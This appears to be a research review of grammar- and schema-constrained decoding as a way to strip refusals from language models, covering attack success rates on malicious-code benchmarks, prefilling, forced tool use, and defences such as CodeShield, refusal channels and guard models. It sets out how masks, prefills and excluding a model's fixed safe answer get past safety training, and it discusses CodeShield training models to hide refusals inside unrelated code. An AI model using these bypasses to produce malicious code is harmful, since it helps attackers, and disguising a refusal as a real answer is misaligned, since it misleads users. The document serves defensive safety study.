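Dividing the stricter average by the attack success rate gives almost exactly two thirds for the local models, with or without the grammar. For the hosted models, it gives 50% without the grammar and 54% with it. The grammar produced many more harmful answers, and on average these were about as likely to do what was asked as the harmful answers the models gave without it.

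LLaMA3-8B didn't fit the pattern. On the RMCBench requests, its attack success rate rose only slightly, from 60.26% to 63.37%. On MalwareBench it rose from 48.65% to 70.10%, but the stricter measure fell from 33.96% to 26.98%. The model wrote harmful-looking code more often but met the request less often. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result, but masking may have pushed the model into improbable programs, as it did in the TypeScript experiments of Biagiola and colleagues.

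The choice of programming language made little difference in a smaller test. Attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded more than 70% of the time with each of three languages' grammars, compared with less than 40% when the model could write freely.

Zhang and colleagues also ran six attacks from earlier research, five of which work by changing the prompt. On the local models, only one of the six increased both measures on average. That attack, designed for coding requests, raised the attack success rate by 16 percentage points, compared with 27 for the grammar. Several general-purpose attacks produced less harmful answers than the plain request did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that elaborate prompts reduce the quality of the code, whereas software developers adopted grammars to improve it.

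### Why so many answers were harmful to begin with

Even without any constraint on their output, the safety-trained local models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests for malicious code. This is partly because a request with no openly malicious term can look like an ordinary programming task. Of the 182 requests from RMCBench, 80 contain such a term, while the other 102 only describe what the program should do. The 11 models that Chen and colleagues tested refused 60.80% of the openly malicious requests on average, but only 28.43% of the descriptions.

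Models may also be less cautious about code than about prose. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, review thirteen collections of malicious coding requests, including the two used here. They cite their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all requests for information on harmful topics but complied more often with matching requests for working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. These models could refuse in prose but often didn't, so a grammar can't be the only reason models comply with harmful coding requests.

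A high starting rate of harmful answers limits how far the grammar can raise it. Qwen2.5-7B already gave harmful answers to 74.18% of the RMCBench requests, so its rate could rise by at most 26 points, and it rose by 11. One way to allow for this is to divide the increase by the share of answers that were safe before. On the local models, 45.08% of answers were safe before and the harmful rate rose by an average of 26.90 points, a net loss of about 60% of the safe answers. On the hosted models, 78.00% were safe before and the rate rose by 45.39 points, a net loss of about 58%. The effect looks much larger on the hosted models mainly because more of their answers were safe to begin with.

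Under the grammar, about 18% of the local models' answers and 33% of the hosted models' answers weren't harmful, although none could be a refusal in prose. Some models must therefore have assigned substantial probability to harmless or useless code even before anyone trained them to.

### How far to trust the judge

All these rates depend on an automated judge. Zhang and colleagues checked it by evaluating 100 randomly chosen answers themselves, and they agreed with it on 87% for harmfulness and 85% for the stricter measure. With a sample of 100, the true agreement rate for harmfulness could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.

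Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, shows what a figure of this size can conceal. One collection has 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, and human annotators judged 73 of them to be successful attacks. A common judging method was right about 85.5% of the answers, but its precision was only 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks. Because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, the method would have given an attack success rate of 26%, close to the annotators' 22%.

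A judge's errors don't cancel out if they mostly go one way, and there is some reason to suspect that they do with code. When Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4 as a judge for RMCBench, it was almost always right about refusals and clearly harmful answers. But it labeled 27 of 38 unclear answers harmful, and many of these were meaningless code fragments. If a grammar leads a model to produce more fragments, a judge with the same weakness will count too many successes.

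*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is harsher on automated judges. It compared them with human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests and found that their performance often fell to near chance. Judges' mistakes accounted for part of the apparent success of some attacks, especially attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a judge rates most harmful. The grammar experiment didn't select answers this way, so its results don't have that source of inflation. The labelled answers were also unusually hard to judge, because another judge had already flagged all of them as harmful.

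For a rough estimate of how much the judge's errors could matter, suppose it was wrong about 13% of the answers in each condition, and that all its errors were missed attacks without the grammar and false alarms with it. It would then have exaggerated the increase by 26 percentage points. That would cancel almost the entire average increase on the local models but leave about 19 points on the hosted ones. Such a one-sided pattern is unlikely, and even this would not cancel the increase of more than 50 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Small differences between models deserve less confidence. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which one judge found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more vulnerable to an attack than Claude Haiku (40% against 24%), while another judge found the reverse (36% against 64%).

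The stricter measure is also limited because the judge only read the programs and nobody ran them. According to Young and Moody, Saha and colleagues gave the same 182 requests from RMCBench to coding agents and tested whether the code worked. The agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, but only 27% ran from start to finish. Those agents used other models, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that a judge's view of a program's purpose doesn't reliably show whether the program would run.

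### GPT-5's fixed answer

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini resisted the grammar better than the other models. Zhang and colleagues found that both often answered malicious requests with the same simple, harmless code pattern. When the researchers changed the grammar to exclude this pattern, the attack success rate on the RMCBench requests rose from 55.49% to 70.30% for GPT-5 and from 53.48% to 63.75% for GPT-5-mini. On the stricter measure, GPT-5 went from 43.96% to 53.65%.

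After the change, a third of the GPT-5 answers on RMCBench that had not been harmful became harmful. The other two thirds stayed safe, so in those cases the model wrote either other harmless code or programs that didn't work. Still, an attacker can easily identify and exclude a safe answer that always takes the same form. Zhang and colleagues concluded that safe code has to vary in structure, and they built their training method around this requirement.

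### Ranking three kinds of answer

The method, called CodeShield, teaches a model to rank three kinds of answer to a malicious request:

1. a refusal in ordinary prose;
2. harmless code that has nothing to do with the request and varies widely in structure;
3. code that does what the request asks.

Zhang and colleagues call the harmless code in the middle of this ranking "honeypot code". A model that has learned the ranking refuses in prose whenever it can. If a grammar blocks the refusal, harmless code is the highest-ranked option left.

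The training doesn't require the model to detect the grammar. It uses the model's ordinary probabilities, without a mask, and a model trained this way gives harmless code a higher probability than harmful code whether or not a constraint is active. Users normally don't see this part of the ranking, because the refusal ranks above both. Masking can reveal it, but masking works one token at a time and the training ranks whole answers, so only a test can show whether the ranking holds during generation.

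### The loss that enforces the ranking

To teach the order, Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the ideal solution of reward-based training, which multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. They turned the equation around to express the reward in terms of the probabilities:

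r(y) = β log( P(y) / P₀(y) ) + C

Here P(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to a given request, and P₀(y) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before the training. A higher β keeps the trained model closer to the copy. C is the same for every answer to the same request.

A standard model of human choice, due to Bradley and Terry, says that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. C disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a pair in which y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one, the loss is

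L = −log σ( β log[ P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺) ] − β log[ P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training averages this loss over all the pairs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Each adjustment tries to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the other one. It is larger for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly relative to the frozen copy.

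In one training pair for the sports assistant that usually declines to name a favourite team, for example, the preferred answer gives a harmless fact about a match and the rejected answer names a favourite. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the loss for this pair falls to 0.49 with β at 0.1.

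| Reply | Before | After | Before, declining forbidden | After, declining forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 97% | 97.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives a harmless fact | 0.2% | 2% | 6.7% | 87.7% |
| Names a favourite | 2.8% | 0.28% | 93.3% | 12.3% |

Another pair has declining as the preferred answer and the fact as the rejected one. It keeps the fact from becoming so likely that the assistant gives it when it could decline.

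The loss has a weakness, because it depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. In the example, it would be the same if the fact had become half as likely and the favourite 200 times less likely. Both answers would then have lost probability, some of which could go to other, unwanted replies. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports a case in which DPO training meant to encourage refusals reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem arose when the model represented the two answers in a pair similarly, and removing such pairs largely prevented it. The risk is relevant here because harmful and harmless programs may resemble each other more than code resembles a refusal. However, the harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues measured became rarer in every test.

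### Building the training pairs

No existing safety dataset was suitable, so Zhang and colleagues assembled one:

1. A language model searched PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and found 744 requests for malicious code.
2. Another model used these as a starting point to bring the total to 2,000.
3. The same model wrote a refusal for each request.
4. The model that was to receive the training supplied the harmful code by answering under a grammar.
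5. For each request, the researchers drew five programs at random from OpenCodeInstruct, a large collection of ordinary coding tasks and solutions.

Each of the five programs appeared in two pairs, once as the worse answer next to the refusal and once as the better answer next to the harmful code. There were 20,000 pairs in total. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary coding tasks so that the models would keep their programming skills.

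Drawing the programs at random meets both of the method's requirements. A program chosen without looking at the request almost certainly doesn't fulfil it, and a set of random programs has no shared structure for an attacker to exclude. Zhang and colleagues tested one to ten programs per request. Attacks tended to succeed less often as the number rose, and coding ability hardly changed. Variety seems to help in other parts of safety training too. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that models learn to refuse requests phrased in familiar grammatical forms, and that more varied phrasing in the training data made refusals depend much less on form.

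### Results on three models

To test whether the harmless code was necessary, Zhang and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on refusals alone. They used the same requests and settings, but every pair contrasted a prose refusal with harmful code. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the two collections.

| Model and condition | Original | Refusal-only training | CodeShield |
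|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no rule | 28.36% | 5.41% | 2.08% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, grammar | 83.11% | 77.39% | 5.57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no rule | 71.88% | 34.33% | 22.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 84.28% | 45.53% | 5.61% |
| LLaMA3-8B, no rule | 54.46% | 9.52% | 4.82% |
| LLaMA3-8B, grammar | 66.74% | 46.64% | 7.87% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gives the clearest result. After refusal-only training, it gave harmful answers to about one request in twenty in ordinary use, but to more than three in four under the grammar, almost as many as before the training. CodeShield reduced the rate under the grammar from 83.11% to 5.57%, and the stricter measure from 54.12% to 2.78%.

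Refusal-only training did better on the other two models. Under the grammar, it cut the rate by nearly half on Qwen2.5-7B and by 30% on LLaMA3-8B, so "largely ineffective" describes it well only for the coding model. Some benefit is expected because the training pairs include harmful code as the worse answer, and making such code less likely should sometimes let harmless code become more likely than harmful code. CodeShield directly trains models to prefer harmless code to harmful code, and it left far fewer harmful answers on all three models.

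After CodeShield training, Qwen2.5-7B was safer with the grammar than without it. Without the grammar, it still gave harmful answers to 22.60% of requests, possibly because all the harmful examples in its training came from answers written under a grammar. Answers written without a grammar often start with a sentence of explanation before any code, and the training may have done less to discourage such answers.

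### What the training costs

Zhang and colleagues measured coding ability on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming exercises with tests that check each solution. The table gives the average share of exercises solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Original | Refusal-only training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.60% | 65.43% | 66.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.29% | 44.93% | 51.53% |
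| LLaMA3-8B | 53.70% | 45.15% | 46.92% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost less than two points. Qwen2.5-7B improved overall because its MBPP score rose from 37.40% to 44.93%, probably thanks to the extra coding tasks in its training, though its HumanEval score fell by three points. LLaMA3-8B lost nearly seven points, or about one in eight of the exercises it could solve before. Zhang and colleagues consider these losses acceptable, but a developer who depended on LLaMA3-8B might not. All three models scored even lower on this measure after refusal-only training, so the harmless code doesn't appear to have caused the losses.

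Neither set of exercises shows how the trained models treat legitimate requests that sound suspicious, such as a security professional's request for code that scans networks or tests passwords. A model that has learned to answer malicious requests with unrelated programs could answer these the same way, and the experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

### An attacker who adapts

GPT-5's fixed answer had failed when the grammar changed, so Zhang and colleagues tested CodeShield against an attacker who knows about the defence. The attacker was another language model, which read the trained model's answer and tightened the grammar to exclude any harmless code the answer contained. The trained model then answered again, and this repeated for up to ten rounds.

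| Model and collection | Ordinary grammar | Adapted grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, RMCBench | 7.69% | 6.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MalwareBench | 3.44% | 4.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMCBench | 7.88% | 12.64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MalwareBench | 3.33% | 8.61% |
| LLaMA3-8B, RMCBench | 6.04% | 10.80% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MalwareBench | 9.69% | 8.79% |

The attack success rate rose by about five points in three of the six tests and changed little in the rest. Zhang and colleagues attribute these small changes to the variety of the harmless code. A grammar that excluded all of it would also exclude many of the structures a malicious program needs.

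The test probably underestimates what a persistent attacker could do, because it counted only the answer from the last round. Unless the process stopped at the first harmful answer, an attacker who saved the best of the ten would have succeeded more often. The test also changed only the grammar, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it to remove its safety training. CodeShield protects a model whose weights stay as the developer left them, so it is most useful when a provider runs the model and customers control only the format.

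### Refusals that look like answers

Unrelated code hides the refusal from people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a developer uses a coding tool that always applies a grammar and asks for a program that deletes duplicate photographs. If the model mistakes this for an attempt to destroy someone's files, CodeShield's training encourages it to return unrelated code, such as a program that sorts a list of numbers. The program is valid and may run without errors, but the developer can't tell from it that the model has declined or why. A person who reads the code will see that it's wrong and may conclude that the model is incompetent. An automated system that checks only the syntax will accept it.

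Zhang and colleagues considered having the model refuse in a fixed form of code that an honest user could recognise. They rejected the idea because an attacker could recognise it too and exclude it from the grammar. Any recognisable refusal has this weakness if it must appear in text whose format the user controls. A provider could avoid the problem by reporting refusals separately from the constrained text, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can ignore those reports.

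A longer preference order might serve honest users better. The model could learn to refuse in prose if possible, to refuse within the code if the grammar allows that, and to write unrelated code only when it can do neither. Most honest users would then see an explanation, because an ordinary grammar usually permits comments. An attacker who blocked the explanation would get the same unrelated code as before. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this order, and the model would have to learn a more complicated distinction from the same kind of training pairs.

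## What providers can do when users set the output format

CodeShield has to disguise a refusal as code because the model can write only in a format that the user controls. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can let the model refuse outside that format. It can also remove some of the user's controls, screen requests and answers, or apply its own safety rule during decoding.

### A refusal that doesn't have to fit the format

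A refusal channel is a way for a model to decline a request whatever output format the user has set. OpenAI offers one in Structured Outputs, the feature that makes its models follow a user's JSON schema. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, that models could still refuse unsafe requests. According to its current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, a refusal need not match the schema, so it appears in a separate field called "refusal".

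Without a schema, the sports assistant declines to name a favourite team 97% of the time, but it always names one under a schema that accepts only "A" or "B". If the provider's software let the model choose between declining and answering before the schema took effect, the assistant would still decline 97% of the time, and the mask would shape only the other 3% of replies. OpenAI may build its refusal channel differently, but any such channel has to leave the decision to refuse outside the mask.

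The program that called the model has to check for a refusal before it reads the data. It also has to check why the text ended before treating it as a complete record, because a length limit or a content filter can cut the JSON short. A program that skips these checks may crash or mistake a refusal for an empty result. When the program finds a refusal, it can show it to the user, so the developer who wanted to delete duplicate photographs would know that the model had declined and could rephrase the request.

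The "refusal" field isn't always reliable. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, users complained of refusals that left the field empty, although one got it to work with a strict schema.

The channel is also meant for safety refusals. When a request doesn't match the schema, OpenAI warns that the model will still try to fill in the fields and may invent values. The company suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in such cases. Every field is mandatory, so the schema must list "null" as an accepted value wherever the model should be able to leave a gap. Otherwise, the model is in much the same position as GPT-5.5 was when it invented a mood for all 20 of Usman's customers.

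Besides setting a schema, users of OpenAI's models can write a grammar that constrains the input to a custom tool, a program that the model can call. By default the model can decline in prose instead of calling the tool, but a setting can force it to call a particular tool. In the malicious-code experiments, GPT-5 gave more harmful answers under a grammar, so the refusal field for schemas evidently did not prevent misuse through grammars.

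### Taking controls away from users

A provider can refuse to accept some constraints. The clearest case is prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the model's response. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling for skipping introductions and enforcing formats such as JSON. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests when it was given the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

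Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept pre-written openings to their responses on any of the main hosting platforms, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Agno, which makes software for AI agents, had to change its product because conversations that ended with an assistant turn had started to fail, sometimes without an error message.

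Anthropic has also restricted forced tool use, in which a developer requires the model to call a tool and so rules out a reply in prose. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the model rejects such requests, and Anthropic lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers can still offer tools, but the model may answer in text instead. Those who need valid JSON can use a strict schema for the tool's input or for the answer.

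Under a newer restriction described in Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 return an error if a program edits the instructions, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. This stops a user from placing the model's genuine reasoning in a context that the model never saw. The check does not apply if the program leaves that reasoning out.

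OpenAI's reference page still offers logit bias and log-probabilities, with the warning that reasoning models support fewer settings. Microsoft's 2025 list of settings that reasoning models don't accept included both, along with temperature and repetition penalties. One thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In another, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used them to measure confidence asks for a replacement.

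In these notices, providers don't give safety as the reason for the restrictions. Since Microsoft's list includes harmless settings such as temperature, the limits on reasoning models may have more to do with how providers run those models than with preventing attacks. The effect on safety is the same either way, because users can't ban the words of a refusal if the software won't accept the bias.

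If a provider withdraws these controls, users can still set a schema, a feature businesses depend on. Limiting the schema's size, as OpenAI does with caps of 5,000 properties and ten levels of nesting, does not ensure that the model can refuse, because a schema with one field and two permitted values is enough to exclude a refusal. A provider that keeps schemas therefore needs a refusal channel or some other safeguard.

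### Reading the prompt, the format and the answer together

The format itself can contain a request. Suppose a user of the cookery assistant, which should decline poems, writes only "Fill in this form about rain". The form has a field for a title and four more fields, each described as a line that rhymes with the one before. A filter that checks only the prompt will miss the request for a poem. Checking only the answer can be just as uninformative, since a reader can't interpret "A" without knowing that the field was called "favourite team".

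A check on constrained output needs the prompt, the finished answer and the format, including its field names, descriptions and permitted values. OpenAI's chat interface has an optional moderation setting that can score or block the input and the output, but the reference page lists no separate setting for the format. The moderation setting can protect a developer from misbehaving users, but it can't protect the provider from a malicious developer, who can leave it off. For that, the provider has to run a check that its customers can't disable.

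The check takes time, so a provider can either hold back the answer until the check finishes or let the user read text that it may later withdraw. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues measured the time and memory used by a guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The guard model, which had 8 billion parameters, needed nearly half a second and 938 megabytes of memory for an answer of 10,000 tokens, and both figures grew in proportion to the answer's length.

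False alarms can be a bigger problem than delay. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a check blocks 95% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 harmful ones and 2,997 harmless ones, so about 97% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Filtering also has theoretical limits under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also proves that in some settings, no efficient filter can recognise harmful answers.

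### Having the model reassess its answer

A guard model reads the text from outside. Any-Depth Alignment uses the model that is writing the answer. Chat models receive a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, in which a short marker opens each of the assistant's turns. During safety training, refusals nearly always come straight after this marker. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that inserting it again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. Their first method works as follows:

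1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished answer to a side branch.
2. It adds the marker there and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software returns it to the user and ends the answer.
4. Otherwise it discards the branch, and the original answer continues unchanged.

The second method doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It reads the network's internal activity at the inserted marker, a list of numbers h, and calculates

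P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ, as in the DPO loss, gives a value between 0 and 1, and w and b are weights learned from examples. The examples came from 30,000 conversations, 20,000 of them harmless, with a reading every 25 tokens. On conversations held back from training, the classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time. Readings taken at the last word of the answer, without the marker, gave consistently worse results.

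The table compares both methods with other defences on Gemma-2-9B. For the second column, the researchers supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer and averaged the results over four sets of harmful requests. The other columns show false alarms on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Harmful answers refused or stopped | False alarms, MMLU | False alarms, XSTest |
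|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 55.6% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | 93.4% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (guard model) | 98.0% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Marker, written reassessment | 87.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Marker, reading of activity | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

For the last four rows, a false alarm means that one of the periodic checks flagged the answer. These false alarms don't include the model's own mistaken refusals, which were 14.0% on XSTest.

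Reading the activity took about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer was, because the software reuses calculations the network has already done. The activity-based check also kept working after further training. When the harmful opening was 100 tokens long, 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the refusal rate of a model with recovery training from 90% to 10%, but the activity-based check still worked more than 99% of the time after 1,000 steps. Written reassessment depends more on how well the developer trained the model. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% even with 500-token openings, but did less well on a DeepSeek model, where the activity-based check still worked almost perfectly.

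Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested pre-written openings, adversarial prompts and fine-tuning, but not schemas or grammars. With a schema or grammar, the side branch would have to be exempt from the user's format, or the mask would remove the refusal there too. The provider would also need a refusal channel to deliver the result. Because the checks happen at intervals, a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the software stops the answer.

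### Masking unsafe tokens

Masking can remove refusals, but providers can also use it to remove unsafe continuations. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* does this with a classifier, which uses the network's internal activity to give each candidate token a value V. This value is the probability that the answer will end up safe if the model chooses that token and then continues freely. The software masks every token whose value is below a threshold c, just as the earlier filter masked every token containing "e".

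The version of the sports assistant that sometimes gives a harmless fact shows how the two uses interact. The user's format again requires a sentence beginning with a team's name. Suppose, for simplicity, that the provider's filter can judge whole replies and removes any that name a favourite.

| Rules in force | Declines | Gives a harmless fact | Names a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
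| User's format | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Provider's filter | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When both rules apply, the assistant always gives the harmless fact, although nobody trained it to prefer that answer. But if the user's format accepts only "A" or "B", no reply satisfies both rules, so the provider has to stop and report a refusal separately.

In practice, the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary distribution and keeps the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest safety estimate. This fallback keeps ordinary conversations going, but if the format permits only unsafe answers, it would select the least unsafe one.

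The estimates may also be too optimistic when the user constrains the format. In the earlier example of two opening words, the assistant named a team only 10% of the time after "Honestly", so a perfect classifier would rate that word 90% safe. That rating assumes the model can still decline later. If the user's format forbids declining, the assistant reaches a point where every permitted token leads to naming a team. A provider would need to train the classifier on answers written under the same kinds of constraint, which the experiments did not do.

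A higher threshold blocks more harmful answers but also interferes with more safe ones. For a request that the model normally answers safely with probability p, the share of safe answers in which the filter rejects a token is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

If p is 0.9, the limit is about 3% with a threshold of 0.2, 11% with 0.5 and 44% with 0.8. The proof assumes perfect values of V. Because a real classifier makes mistakes, the researchers instead use answers known to be safe to adjust the threshold until the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them.

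| Requests | Harmless answers, no filter | Harmless answers, filter | Chosen limit on interference with safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 65% |

The improvement is substantial, but the limits allowed a lot of interference. The actual rate stayed close to the chosen limit, so on PKU-SafeRLHF the filter probably altered most of the answers that were already safe. Many of these changes may have been small, since rejecting a single token counts as interference. The safety scores also call for some caution, because the same small Llama model labelled the classifier's training examples and judged the final answers.

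Other decoding methods look further ahead. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a method that gives each answer a safety budget. The software deducts a penalty for unsafe text as the answer grows and searches for continuations that don't use up the budget. They report safe answers 91.04% of the time for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3. They also prove that an ideal version is safe with a probability approaching one, but "safe" means within the budget, so the guarantee depends on how well the penalty function identifies unsafe text.

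### When users run the model themselves

All of these defences depend on software that the provider controls, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that such a user could disable the checkpoints or stop inserting the marker, and recommend their method for servers that an operator controls. The user can also delete a value filter, because it is a step in the decoding loop.

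A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can apply the same protections as a developer that hosts its own model, but customers who object to them can move to another host or download the weights. The open-weight model's developer can publish safeguards with it but has no technical way to make anyone use them.

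## What a forced answer shows about a model's safety training

Changing only the decoding rule leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. If a model refuses a request without the rule and answers it correctly with the rule, the ability to answer must already have been in the weights. People who argue that safety training is fragile start from this inference. They claim that training taught the model to decline, mostly in the first few words of a reply, but left the dangerous capability intact, so a feature meant for formatting data can bring it out.

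### Refused in prose, answered with a letter

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence for this view. The researchers used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question in two forms, one with four options and an instruction to answer with a letter, and the other as an open question, which they repeated eight or ten times.

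Llama refused many of the open questions and Qwen somewhat fewer, but both refused the multiple-choice versions very rarely, if at all. They picked the right letter about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on questions they had never refused, so whether a model refused a question was almost unrelated to whether it could recognise the answer.

Epifantsev and colleagues also measured how closely Llama's internal activity matched a direction associated with refusing, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Open questions that the model mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions with answer options scored under 0.04, close to the 0.03 of harmless questions. When the researchers disabled the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letter, the probability of opening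 with a typical refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although the effect was small, and weaker still in Qwen.

### Who chose, and who wrote the answer

Defenders of safety training can reply that a mask removes the safe answer the model had learned. GPT-5.5 invented reactions when a schema allowed no honest value, but that is a poor reason to call its honesty in free text superficial. Likewise, a model's failure to refuse when the mask blocks refusal isn't evidence that it learned refusal badly.

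This reply doesn't apply to the WMDP result. No mask was active there, so both models could have opened with a refusal, but an instruction to give a letter was enough to stop them. This may be partly because training also teaches models to follow a requested format. Epifantsev and colleagues cite Góral and colleagues (2025), who found that when every option was wrong, models with alignment training tended to pick one anyway and abstained less readily than models without it. If format training is part of the cause, it conflicts with safety training, and models often follow the format instead of refusing.

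Another objection is that the model may not have written all of the forced answer itself. WMDP supplies four options for each question, so a choice among them conveys at most two bits of information. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and earlier research found that models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. A correct letter is therefore evidence that a model recognises an answer, which is weaker than evidence that it could write one. The objection also has some force against a template that supplies half the words, but very little against a program of several hundred tokens written under an ordinary programming grammar, since the grammar contains nothing about the task.

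### What questionnaires show about forced answers

The broadest reply is that a model's forced answers don't measure how it behaves when it can respond freely. Researchers can test this harmlessly with opinion surveys, because they have often made language models choose among a few fixed answers.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions and offers no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had used prompts meant to make models pick a side. They gave ten models the same options without that pressure. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 answers that didn't fit the test, the model said it couldn't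 express an opinion in 95, gave arguments for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only 6. A mask that allowed only the test's options would have turned all 100 answers into agreement or disagreement.

They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts and opinion pieces about the same propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it picked an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote prose, and Mistral did the same on 23. The reverse never happened, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself encouraged agreement. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so this wasn't a clean comparison of forced and free answers. The written answers also varied with the prompt. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10, though both did so more often in the multiple-choice format, on 23 and 14 propositions.

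The gap also appears on exam questions, not just opinion questions. In *My Answer is C*, also from 2024, Wang and colleagues gave their six models a standard set of exam questions. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused in writing to answer any question in a section on moral scenarios, but taking its most probable option letter still produced an answer to each. When they shuffled the options of their survey questions ten times, the written answers changed less than the top-ranked letters for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and advised researchers to inspect the written answer.

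Newer models have the same problem. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models rate possible responses to a situation one by one, choose between pairs of them, and write a response of their own. In one case GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred a different response in all eight pairings, and then wrote about safety and legal options. For the 17 model configurations with complete data, the researchers ranked ten human values by how strongly each kind of answer expressed them. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but only 0.50 for choices and free answers. Some of that difference may be measurement error, since the software detected values in only 53.1% of the free answers.

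Another part of the same study helps explain the mismatch. When the researchers offered a model a choice between its own earlier answer and one they had supplied, all 17 configurations that met their criteria for this test preferred their own, with a median preference of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. A forced choice can therefore agree well with free behaviour if the model's free answer is one of the options. If the format excludes refusals, the two cannot agree in this way on any request the model would have refused.

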